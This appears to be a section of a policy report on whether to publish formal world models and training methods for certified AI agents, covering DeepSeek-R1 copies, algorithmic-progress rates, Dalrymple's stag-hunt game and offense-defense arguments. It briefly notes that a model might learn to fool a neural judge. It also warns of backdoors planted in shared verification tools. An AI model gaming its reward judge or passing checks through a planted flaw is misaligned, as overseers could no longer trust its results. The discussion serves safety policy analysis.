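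In some cases, safety research and capability research may be the same work. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate a *value function*, which predicts how much reward a policy will collect from each state. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that, with the right reward, the value function of a policy that meets its specification also contains a certificate. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step once it reaches its goal and stays there, and each later point counts 10% less than the one before. The value is then 10 at the goal, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting each value from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, a score that falls with every step towards the goal. A better way to estimate value functions would therefore help both certification and ordinary training. Abate and colleagues have so far tested this only in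 small grid worlds, where they could calculate the values exactly.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its copies

These methods are too new and specialised to show what happens when a useful recipe becomes public. DeepSeek-R1 is a better case. DeepSeek released this reasoning model in January 2025, with its weights and a paper on how the company had trained it. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), was already public. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward *rᵢ*. The *advantage* of an answer is

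*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, no answer beats the average, which is why DeepSeek's Lean prover could learn nothing from problems it failed every time. PPO normally trains a second network to predict the reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes less computation.

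*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) traces how DeepSeek got from GRPO to R1. The company first trained its base model, V3, into R1-Zero without any worked examples, using simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. It did not use a neural network as the judge because it had found that the model might learn to fool one in large-scale training. For R1, DeepSeek added a small set of human-designed examples at the start and trained in four stages. The paper also describes two failed attempts, so readers know which approaches not to try first.

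DeepSeek's published description of how it trained R1 had large gaps. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek did not release its training data or the settings for its training stages. The missing data included 800,000 examples, mostly R1's own solutions, that DeepSeek had used to train smaller models.

Other groups quickly set out to fill the gaps. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists several of these groups' projects. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, started Open-R1 to reproduce the whole process in public. A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried to get the same behaviour from small models, and TinyZero, from Berkeley, aimed to do it cheaply. By April, the best open copy of R1-Zero with about 7 billion parameters scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME,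 a difficult American school maths competition.

By May, Zhang and colleagues could compare eight public datasets of worked solutions, most of which R1 had generated. The table shows results from three of these projects, AM, Light-R1 and LIMO, alongside those of DeepSeek's own smaller model. All four started from 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

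| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own smaller model | 800,000, unpublished | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the top three scores are practically equal. So outsiders had matched one of DeepSeek's models within about 100 days, without its data. Some of the copying must also have taken little compute, since a training run on 817 examples is short, and another project, S1k-1.1, picked 1,000 examples specifically for training with minimal resources.

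But these projects trained their models on R1's answers, which they could get because DeepSeek had released the model. The recipe alone seems to produce weaker models. DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 55.5%, compared with 43.3% for the open copy of R1-Zero at the same size. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways too, but it suggests that small groups gained more from the weights than from the paper.

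Some of the other scores are less reliable. Several of the open datasets contain problems from MATH500, a popular test, so a model trained on them may have seen the answers. Only the reports on Light-R1 and LIMO describe proper steps to remove test problems from the training data.

### Open collections of training environments

GRPO needs problems and a program that can score the answers. One very simple training environment is a maths problem with a known answer, plus a program that recognises that answer in any form. Open-R1 published 220,000 maths problems and checked most of the solutions with a free program called Math Verify. Another open collection, Synthetic-1, has 894,000 examples, including coding problems that a computer can score by running the code.

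These numbers make the collections look more varied than they are. Many take problems from the same source, NuminaMath, and most concentrate on maths and coding. Zhang and colleagues found much less material on science, logic puzzles and open-ended questions, where answers are often harder to score automatically.

Collections of machine-control tasks also exist, but the tasks are small. Kresse and colleagues took a spacecraft-docking task from a public competition for verification tools, and Žikelić and colleagues added noise to a nine-room environment that other researchers had built. Neither collection would help anyone run a chemical plant, so publishing a formal model of a chemical plant would make existing public training methods more useful.

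### A method and a domain model as things to release

A training method takes much less text to describe than a world model. The main steps of R1's training fit on a page, and *BernBRS* lists its training settings in one paragraph, while a model of a national grid might need thousands of rules and measurements. A method also applies to more kinds of problem. DeepSeek used GRPO for general reasoning as well as for its Lean prover, but a grid model is useful only for grids.

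This makes a method harder to contain. An engineer who changes jobs can't memorize a grid model, but they can remember that simple rules worked better than a neural judge. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from telling others, but they can hardly avoid using what they know when they choose their next experiment. So Dalrymple wanted the programme to guard against leaks of most concrete algorithmic ideas as well as weights.

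No one can recall a method or a model once people have copies. Still, a copied grid model loses value as the operator builds new lines and closes old plants, and the project can choose who gets the updates. A method loses value only when someone finds a better one, and by then others may have built on it. Zhang and colleagues describe many groups that modified PPO or GRPO after R1 and published their own versions.

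The main counterargument is that a recipe is only a small part of what a developer needs. Copies of R1 show how much the results depend on data. LIMO's team filtered tens of millions of problems to get its 817 examples. Open-R1 got better results from 94,000 of its problems than from all 220,000, possibly because the rest were easier. The Bespoke-Stratos project kept 73% of its maths solutions, up from 25%, after it replaced a rule-based filter with a language model. Details like these can decide whether a recipe works, and people often learn them only by trying.

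A published method may also fail when someone else uses it. Kresse and colleagues used an existing safety-training method, STLGym, on their cruise-control task for 200,000 steps. Some runs lost much of their reward, and none produced a controller that was safe in every test. Because they were comparing STLGym with their own method, they had less reason than its inventors to make it work. But a rival company would face similar trouble with unfamiliar code.

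Using a published training method at full size also takes computing power. Most of the copies of R1 in Zhang and colleagues' survey are small models that started from someone else's open weights, so they don't show that a small group could repeat R1's training at full size. The groups that could do so already have large models, plenty of chips and engineers who know how to fix a failed run, so they need little beyond the published method. Publishing a new training method would therefore probably help leading AI companies more than small groups, even if many more small groups read the paper.

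## How much sooner would capabilities arrive because of a release?

Nobody seems to have measured how much time a published formal world model has saved anyone. An estimate has to compare what developers do after the release with what they would have done without it, and the latter is mostly guesswork. We can start with a simple formula and then look for evidence on each input.

### A formula for the time saved

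Suppose a company wants to train agents in a model of a chemical plant. It could build the model itself in *b* months. If a project publishes one today, the company needs *i* months to integrate it, which means learning the format, fixing errors and connecting it to its own software. If the project publishes nothing, someone else will publish an equivalent in *e* months, which would also take the company *i* months to integrate.

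Without the release, the company has a working model after *b* months or after *e* + *i* months, whichever is sooner. With the release, it has one after *i* months. The release therefore saves at most

min(*b*, *e* + *i*) − *i* = min(*b* − *i*, *e*)

As an invented example, let *b* = 6, *i* = 2 and *e* = 3. Without the release, the company would wait for the other publisher and have its model in month 5. With the release, it would have its model in month 2, which is 3 months sooner. If integration took longer than building, the company would ignore the release and save no time.

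Suppose the company is also waiting for new computers that won't be ready before month 4. Training then starts in month 4 instead of month 5, so the release saves only 1 month. Project managers call the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date the *critical path*. Time saved on any other task doesn't bring the date forward.

Plugging averages into the formula can overestimate the saving. Suppose *b* − *i* is 4 months and the other party is equally likely to publish in 1 month or in 11. The company saves 1 month in the first case and 4 in the second, or 2.5 on average. With the average publication time of 6 months, the formula gives a saving of 4 months.

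A release can also save one company time without speeding up the field. Suppose a market leader has its own plant model and will finish its agent in month 5 with or without the release. A smaller rival would finish in month 20 without it and in month 8 with it. The rival saves a year, but the first such agent still arrives in month 5. The rival's date may matter more for misuse, because a second group would have the agent much earlier.

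### How soon would someone else publish an equivalent?

For general AI models, the lag between closed models and open ones (those with published weights) gives a rough idea of *e*. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured this lag in May 2026 using a score that combines many benchmarks. For each day since the start of the year, they took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag was six months under a stricter test that required the open model to have the higher estimated score. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

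The real gap is probably larger because, as Edwards and Emberson point out, open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a test of furniture assembly from photos, where open models trailed by about seven months. Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable guess for *e* in the case of something that many AI companies want.

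By contrast, hardly anyone is competing to publish a formal model of a chemical plant, so *e* could be many years. The saving then depends on *b*, the time the company would need to build its own, which varies widely. Gemini wrote a correct model of Connect Four in two calls, so *b* is close to zero for a model like that. An audited plant model might take a team years, and most of that time could go into measurements that no language model can supply.

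Using the open-model lag to justify a release is also somewhat circular, because open developers keep up partly by using what others publish, as the copies of DeepSeek-R1 showed. If ten projects each decide that publishing is harmless because the other nine will publish soon, all ten publish, and each is right about *e* only because the others reasoned the same way. A single project can take the lag as given, but a government that funds all ten can't, because its policy could change the lag. The same applies to a treaty that covers them.

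### How much time is a better training method worth?

If a training method cuts the computing needed for training by a factor of *r*, and the field's normal progress cuts it by a factor of *g* each year anyway, releasing the method brings capabilities forward by at most log *r* / log *g* years. A given method therefore saves less time when the field is progressing faster.

Estimates of *g* differ a lot. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

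*C* = *k* log *F* + *q*

Here *q* is the quality of the algorithms and *k* is how much extra computing helps. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average *k* across the families was 0.168. Among the leading models, *q* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But *k* differs considerably between the three families, and the plausible range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

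*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster progress. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the post fits a line through the models that reached that level with record-low compute. Across levels, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of about 60.

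In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, and a reader commented that this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The reader blamed two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient algorithms. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew that claim. The reader still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks. Their forecasts were fairly close, though. The author expected a factor of 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, and the reader's forecast for one capability level implied a factor of about 13.

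The table converts these rates into time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three older or narrower estimates, which are close to one another.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Value of a method that halves compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 3 to 4 times | 6 to 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 4.6 months |
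| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2 months |

A published method that halved the cost of training would bring capabilities forward by two to eight months, and probably less if companies were also buying more chips every year. This estimate is for language models. A method that helps only with controlling machines would do little for a company that makes chatbots.

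MIRI's figures also measure how quickly others can catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, rather than how quickly the frontier advances. Latecomers know that the capability is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs, so they may progress faster than the leader did. The slower rates in the table are perhaps a better guide to how much a release would speed up the whole field, and at those rates a new method would bring capabilities forward by more time.

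Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. If that's right, publishing an algorithm alone would save less time than the table suggests. A formal world model might save more, because it can generate as many checked examples as a developer's compute allows.

### Do large developers gain more from a new method?

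An earlier study estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without the main improvements of the period. The separate gains multiplied to about 22-fold, but combining the improvements in one model gave only about an 8-fold gain because they overlapped. This is another reason to expect a published method to help less than its inventors measured, at least for a developer who already uses several good ones.

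Most of the missing progress seems to come from improvements that work better at larger scale. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the large models of 2023 and attributed 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better way of dividing compute between model size and data. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters. If it holds, algorithmic progress has helped companies with large budgets far more than small groups.

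*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and describes what it could mean in an extreme case, where better algorithms would raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute. Even a much better method would then not help a group already at its limit, while a company with ten times the compute could still use it.

But another possible explanation, from the same appendix, is that researchers found methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year and looked for such methods. In that case, a lab with a small budget might find methods that suit small budgets if it looked for them. These could include methods for training certifiable policies, since researchers have mostly developed those on tasks with a handful of state variables. It is unclear which explanation is right. Ho and colleagues say they had too little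 data to test whether progress depends on scale, and assume that it doesn't.

### What if nobody else can afford the training?

In the 2023 exchange, Kolly suggested that publishing the world model might be acceptable if training in it were too expensive for any other group. We can use the rates above to estimate how long the cost would keep other groups out.

Suppose training an agent in the model takes *R* times as much compute as an outsider can buy. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor of *g* each year, and the outsider's compute grows by a factor of *c* each year, the outsider will be able to train the agent after log *R* / log(*gc*) years. For an invented example with *R* = 100 and no growth in the outsider's compute, the wait is 4.2 years if *g* = 3 and 2.6 years if *g* = 6. But the compute used for notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures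 that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If the outsider's compute grew that fast, the wait would be only 1.8 years with *g* = 3 and 1.4 years with *g* = 6.

In Epoch's data, one gap of about this size closed even sooner. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after training it with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, an estimate Epoch labels speculative. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which has about the same capability score and took 86 times less compute. Within seven months, then, matching Grok 4 no longer required anything near its training compute. This is close to a worst case, because xAI's models have a reputation for using a lot of compute for what they achieve.

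The barrier could also last much longer than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 improved training efficiency at small scale by less than a factor of 100. At that rate, a small group relying only on better algorithms would need more than a decade to close the gap in the example. Language models may also be a poor guide to the cost of simulation. If running the equations accounts for nine-tenths of the cost of training a chemistry agent, a learning algorithm that cost nothing to run would still save only a tenth. To save more, an outsider would need a method that learns from fewer simulated runs, or a fast approximation of the chemistry.

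A barrier that lasts a decade still only delays the problem if the model remains accurate after the barrier is gone, as a model of molecules would.

The condition was also never likely to exclude the richest developers, since the consortium would have to outspend Google, OpenAI and xAI to do so. Budgets vary widely, as the difference between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 shows, so a cost that rules out most of the world's AI developers may still be within reach of a few. Those few are also the most likely to advance the frontier. High training costs may therefore protect against misuse by small groups for a few years, but they do little to prevent acceleration.

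### Safety research that also advances capabilities

The people who would publish formal world models want to make AI safer, so one could argue that the safety gains would justify some acceleration. AI safety researchers have debated this tradeoff for years, mostly for other kinds of work.

Much of the thinking on this question goes back to *differential technological development*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive, so society should speed up those that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn this into advice for governments and funders. The advice works only if people can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and they conclude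 that both are sometimes possible. It is easy to apply to a checker, which has few other uses, but much harder to apply to a training method that makes an agent both safer and better at its job.

Some researchers defend such work by saying it advances safety more than capabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI rejects this defence in *A note about differential technological development*. In his toy example, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI forward by two years leaves 24 years, too few to finish the 25-year pieces.

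If Soares is right, a large multilateral modelling effort looks like a bad tradeoff. Openness mainly speeds up the writing of models, which many institutes can do in parallel for different domains. The mathematical theory behind the guarantees is closer to the kind of work that takes decades.

One reader replied that capability research presumably has a critical path too, so safety researchers who speed up only work that others could do in parallel might not bring AGI any closer. But the reader suspected that Soares thinks few such long steps remain before AGI, in which case this wouldn't help much. Another reply was that moderately capable AI systems could do some of the slow safety research themselves, if progress is gradual enough to leave time for it.

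Epoch AI's more recent *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide up research as a technology that can improve, and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. If such teams can split up work that people had to do in sequence, Soares's 25-year pieces could take less time. But companies would use the same teams to build more capable AI, so it isn't obvious that safety research would gain on balance.

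The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Paul Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI as a step towards harder alignment methods, and it later became part of ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he argues that the acceleration was small, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and because other people would soon have developed RLHF or something that worked about as well. He adds that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable the models were and led to more abrupt progress later. His "wild guess" is that his own work from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

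A critic answered in the comments that ChatGPT differed from the older GPT-3 almost only in its use of RLHF, and that its success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic judged the effect about equal to $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. The critic also thought it unclear that someone else would soon have done the same, because in the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other capabilities lab to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have been about as successful if it had been trained on examples of good conversations instead, and that the public would have noticed how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

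They disagree mainly about *e* in the formula. Christiano thinks an equivalent was months away, and the critic thinks it was further off. "A few days" is weak evidence because Christiano was judging his own work and no one can test what would have happened without RLHF.

Christiano's defence also fits formal world models less well than RLHF. AI companies had an obvious commercial reason to make their models do what users ask. They have less reason to build an audited model of a chemical plant, so *e* is longer. Often this will be because the model isn't worth much to them, and then releasing it does little harm. Release is more worrying when a model would be valuable to many companies but too expensive for any one of them to build. Publicly funded projects are meant to fund such work, and one could bring capabilities forward by years, rather than the days Christiano estimates for RLHF.

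Researchers could at least test how closely a given kind of safety work is tied to capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried this by giving dozens of language models a general capability score and checking how closely it tracked their scores on tests used to measure safety. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, which rates how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, compared with an average of about 68% between pairs of ordinary capability tests. The team also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability.

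This correlation is a good argument against calling every improvement on such a test "safety progress", but it is weaker evidence that safety research speeds up capabilities. Companies that spend more on compute get models that are both more capable and more pleasant to talk to, which would produce the same correlation even if safety research had no side effects. The study also covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

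An experiment could answer the question more directly for a training method. Before publishing the method, a project could train one set of agents with it and another with the best public alternative, using the same compute and the same tasks, none of which have a safety requirement. If the new method's agents earned much more reward, the project would have a value of *r* to put into the formula.

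## What does open research across countries and institutions achieve?

Openness has four main benefits for a project that builds formal world models. Outside experts can find errors in the models and specifications, rival countries can check each other's certificates, people who would bear the risks can argue about how much risk is acceptable, and more institutions adopt the same tools. Some of these benefits require publishing to everyone, but a project can get the rest by showing its work to chosen partners, with less risk of speeding up AI capabilities.

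### Finding errors

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses legal scholar Peter Swire's argument about when openness makes a system more secure. Publishing source code usually makes software more secure, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers can fix the ones that others point out. But an army doesn't publish maps of its minefields, because it has little to learn from outsiders.

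The same checker accepts certificates from every domain, so one bug could make them all worthless. As with source code, anyone who knows enough logic and programming can look for such a bug. A user reported the Lean kernel bug of July 2026, for example.

The people most likely to notice a missing rule about a valve in a model of a chemical plant are engineers who have run such plants, and a project can invite them to review the model. Publishing it to everyone would add many readers but few with that experience. However, a project that invites reviewers chooses its own critics. It could avoid this by letting each partner country send its own engineers. They would have good reason to check the model carefully, since another partner that helps write it could insert an error that lets its own unsafe agents pass.

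Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn about backdoors of this kind in jointly developed verification tools. They propose developing the tools as open source and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. That seems right for a checker, but for a plant model, the project could instead offer the same rewards to invited engineers.

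### Checking a rival's certificates

Dalrymple wants the modelling language and checker to become a platform on which countries and companies can verify one another's certificates against internationally agreed rules. If British and Chinese engineers write their grid models in different languages, neither side's checker can read the other's certificates, and a translation might change what a specification means, as happened with the mistranslated Lean problem. Each side must also be able to inspect the checker and compile its own copy, or it has to trust its rival's software. Publishing the language and checker is the easiest way to arrange this, and it adds little risk.

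The checker also needs the world model that the certificate refers to, but only the countries relying on the certificate have to see that model. Cryptographic proofs that show a claim is true without revealing anything else might eventually let those countries verify the certificate without seeing the model.

A valid certificate covers only one agent, so it can't rule out that the same country is running an uncertified agent in another building. Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, to include checking how much computing a rival uses, and they describe the methods for this as early-stage.

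### Would rivals choose guarantees?

Dalrymple hopes that rivals would agree to use superhuman AI only with guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. An appendix to his thesis models this as a simple game. Two countries each choose once between AI with guarantees and unconstrained AI, which amounts to racing. Winning the race with unconstrained AI that causes no catastrophe is worth 1, losing to a rival whose unconstrained AI works as intended is worth 0.1, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both countries. Dalrymple puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% with unconstrained AI and 0.6% with guarantees. A country that insists on guarantees while the other races wins 5% of the time.

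Guarantees also cost money. For *T* years, AI with guarantees earns only a fraction *α₀* of what unconstrained AI would earn, and after that it earns the full amount. If income a year from now is worth *γ* times as much as income today, the fraction kept overall is

*α* = *α₀*(1 − *γᵀ*) + *γᵀ*

Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate when he wrote, so *γ* = 1/1.0533. He estimates that a successful programme would bring a delay of 10 years and an interim return of 16.9%, which makes *γ*¹⁰ about 0.59 and *α* about 0.66. A's expected payoffs are as follows, and B's are the mirror image.

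| | B uses guarantees | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A uses guarantees | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| A races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51, for example, is the sum of two outcomes. A wins 95% of the time, and half of those wins end in catastrophe, which leaves 0.475. B wins the other 5% of the time and shares the benefits, which adds about 0.03.

If B uses guarantees, A does best by using them too, so neither country has a reason to break the agreement. But if B races, A should also race, because racing then gives it 0.28 instead of 0.08. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. With these payoffs, A should choose guarantees only if it thinks B is at least 57% likely to do the same. Certificates that A can check for itself might provide some of that confidence, but they don't cover hidden projects.

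By Dalrymple's rough estimate, the agreement fails if the delay is longer than 15 years or the interim return is below 5%. With a delay of 20 years and a return of 5%, each country would get 0.38 if both used guarantees, 0.28 if both raced, and 0.49 if it raced alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races although both would be better off if neither did. In a later edition, Dalrymple puts current perceptions at about 30 years and 3%. With those values, each country would rather both raced than both held back.

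The assumed 50% chance of catastrophe matters just as much. Dalrymple chose it as the least confident assumption available, not on the basis of evidence about AI. With everything else unchanged, a country will keep to the agreement only if it puts the risk from unconstrained AI above about 34%, so a government that believed the risk was 10% would race. For a more patient government, one that discounted the future at only 1% a year, the threshold would fall to about 9%.

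Another assumption is that the loser of a race between two countries with guarantees gets at least 99% of what the winner gets, because the project is multilateral and shares its benefits. In the game, about half would be enough, but below that A does better by racing. So a consortium that kept most of the profits for its leading member would remove the incentive that is supposed to hold the agreement together.

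Publishing world models doesn't clearly help with any of this. It might shorten the delay, because more people would be working on the models. But *α₀* is a ratio, so if a published factory model doubles the earnings of both certified and uncertified robots, *α₀* stays the same and guarantees become no more attractive. A release improves the game only if it helps certified agents more than uncertified ones, as a better proof-finding tool might.

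### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Dalrymple warns that a method for making AI obey any specification, if it succeeds, would also make it obey one written without the people affected. He therefore wants groups of stakeholders to deliberate about which risks are acceptable and decide whether to deploy each system.

His example specification shows how much there is to argue about. It requires a less than one in 10,000 chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Someone living near a plant might ask whether that limit applies per day or over the plant's lifetime. They might also object to the comparison with doing nothing. If an overcautious controller fails to prevent a blackout that would have happened anyway, the people who lose their heating don't count as harmed.

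A project can't know in advance who will want to contest such choices, so this benefit does require publication to everyone. People need the specification, a definition of "harmed", and the probability that the verifier calculated, but not a working simulator. A few specifications may reveal weak points that a project has to keep secret, such as which substations must never fail together, but the project can still publish the permitted risk of a blackout.

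Publication is also not enough. Few residents would read a formula in a modelling language, so someone has to explain it to them and then use the answers.

### Common tools, and two early attempts to build them

Models of different domains have to be compatible. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, so a grid model has to use results from an epidemic model. This is much easier if both teams already use the same modelling language. His programme makes its language open source mainly so that people adopt it faster. Publishing to everyone clearly serves that aim better than disclosing only to partners, because a team that has to apply for access will probably use something else.

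Adoption also affects whether companies accept the extra work that safety requires. Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, set out a roadmap for the AI Objectives Institute, which wants the public to have more say in how AI is used. They note that the extra work of formal modelling could slow AI development. They would welcome this if every major lab accepted it, but otherwise some labs might take a riskier path. The researchers therefore wanted to show that a small version of the approach was practical.

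Participatory budgeting shows how most of the roadmap's nine projects fit together. A language model turns a town's proposals into a formal list of every spending plan that fits the budget. Experts estimate what each plan would lead to. Residents say which features of the outcome they care about, such as fairness, and adjust sliders to show how much. A program then looks for the plan that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each could expect if one party, picked at random, decided alone.

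Turan and colleagues planned to do this as open source, but they excluded frontier capabilities, which they thought a full version would need. They report only a little work so far. Dalrymple had written code for bargaining between two parties, and he and three others had spent a few days on experiments in dividing continuous quantities into discrete states, with promising results when there were few dimensions. None of this would help anyone train a powerful agent, and we can't learn much from it about whether open collaboration can produce a large model.

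The Gaia Network is a more decentralised design. Its designers doubted that a massive top-down effort could build the world model, so they proposed a network more like the Web, where anyone could host a model of the system they know best. Models of the same system could compete, and users would choose whichever predicted best. The designers argue that bad models would lose influence as observations came in, much as open-source software improves, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

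The team built a prototype, called Fangorn, in 2023. Each program covered one plot of land, combining satellite data with reports from conservation projects, including some in Colombia, to predict the state of the land and sometimes recommend actions. GPT-4 helped turn expert knowledge into the model's code. The team did not turn the prototype into a product because it lacked funding.

Fangorn is the better evidence that outside contributors can supply useful local knowledge. But the Gaia Network doesn't require strict formal models, and a forecast about farmland falls well short of a certificate. The network's openness also makes restriction harder, because anyone can host models and no single owner could withhold them all.

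### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The same knowledge can help one person carry out an attack and another prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask which effect is larger. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but couldn't have discovered it themselves. How much defenders gain depends on whether a fix exists and how quickly it can spread.

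Software flaws can usually be fixed soon after they are published, since a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to get rid of the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI is often closer to the lock example. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no update can stop people from recognising one another by voice.

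"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Its argument rests on a few examples and considers no benefit of publication except security. It also predates most of the AI systems that people now worry about.

The case for publishing a grid model is even weaker than it is for the locks. If the model shows that three failed switches would black out a city, the operator may need years to install new equipment. The operator is also the main defender and, as a partner in the project, would already have the model. Publishing it would therefore help attackers a great deal and the operator hardly at all. Publishing a checker would help defenders much more than attackers, because every user is a defender who can install the fix.

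Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This argument applies directly to the ten projects described earlier, each of which publishes because it expects the others to.

### What rivals could work on together

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States could share them because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

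They look at four risks of cooperating on AI safety. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm. The table summarises how they assess these risks for four kinds of work.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Often avoidable | Inspectors may learn about hardware | Hidden backdoors |
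| Protocols and standards | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Standards that favour one side's industry |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, though perhaps only a little | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible | Misused computing, backdoors |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible through techniques that bring out a model's full ability | Likely for topics such as cyberattacks | Access to models under test |

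Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than the other two they consider, though they don't rule those out. They don't list formal world models separately. The checker belongs under verification, but a domain model that others can train agents in is closer to shared infrastructure, which is one of the other two areas. Their favourable judgement therefore covers only the checker, which was already the least risky part of the project. They also call formal verification severely underdeveloped for language models and for complex agents that interact with people.

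The Open Skies Treaty suggests a way for rivals to share domain models. Under the treaty, countries allowed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals could similarly agree on how much detail a shared grid model contains. However, a coarser model has to allow for more possibilities, so fewer useful agents would pass the check.

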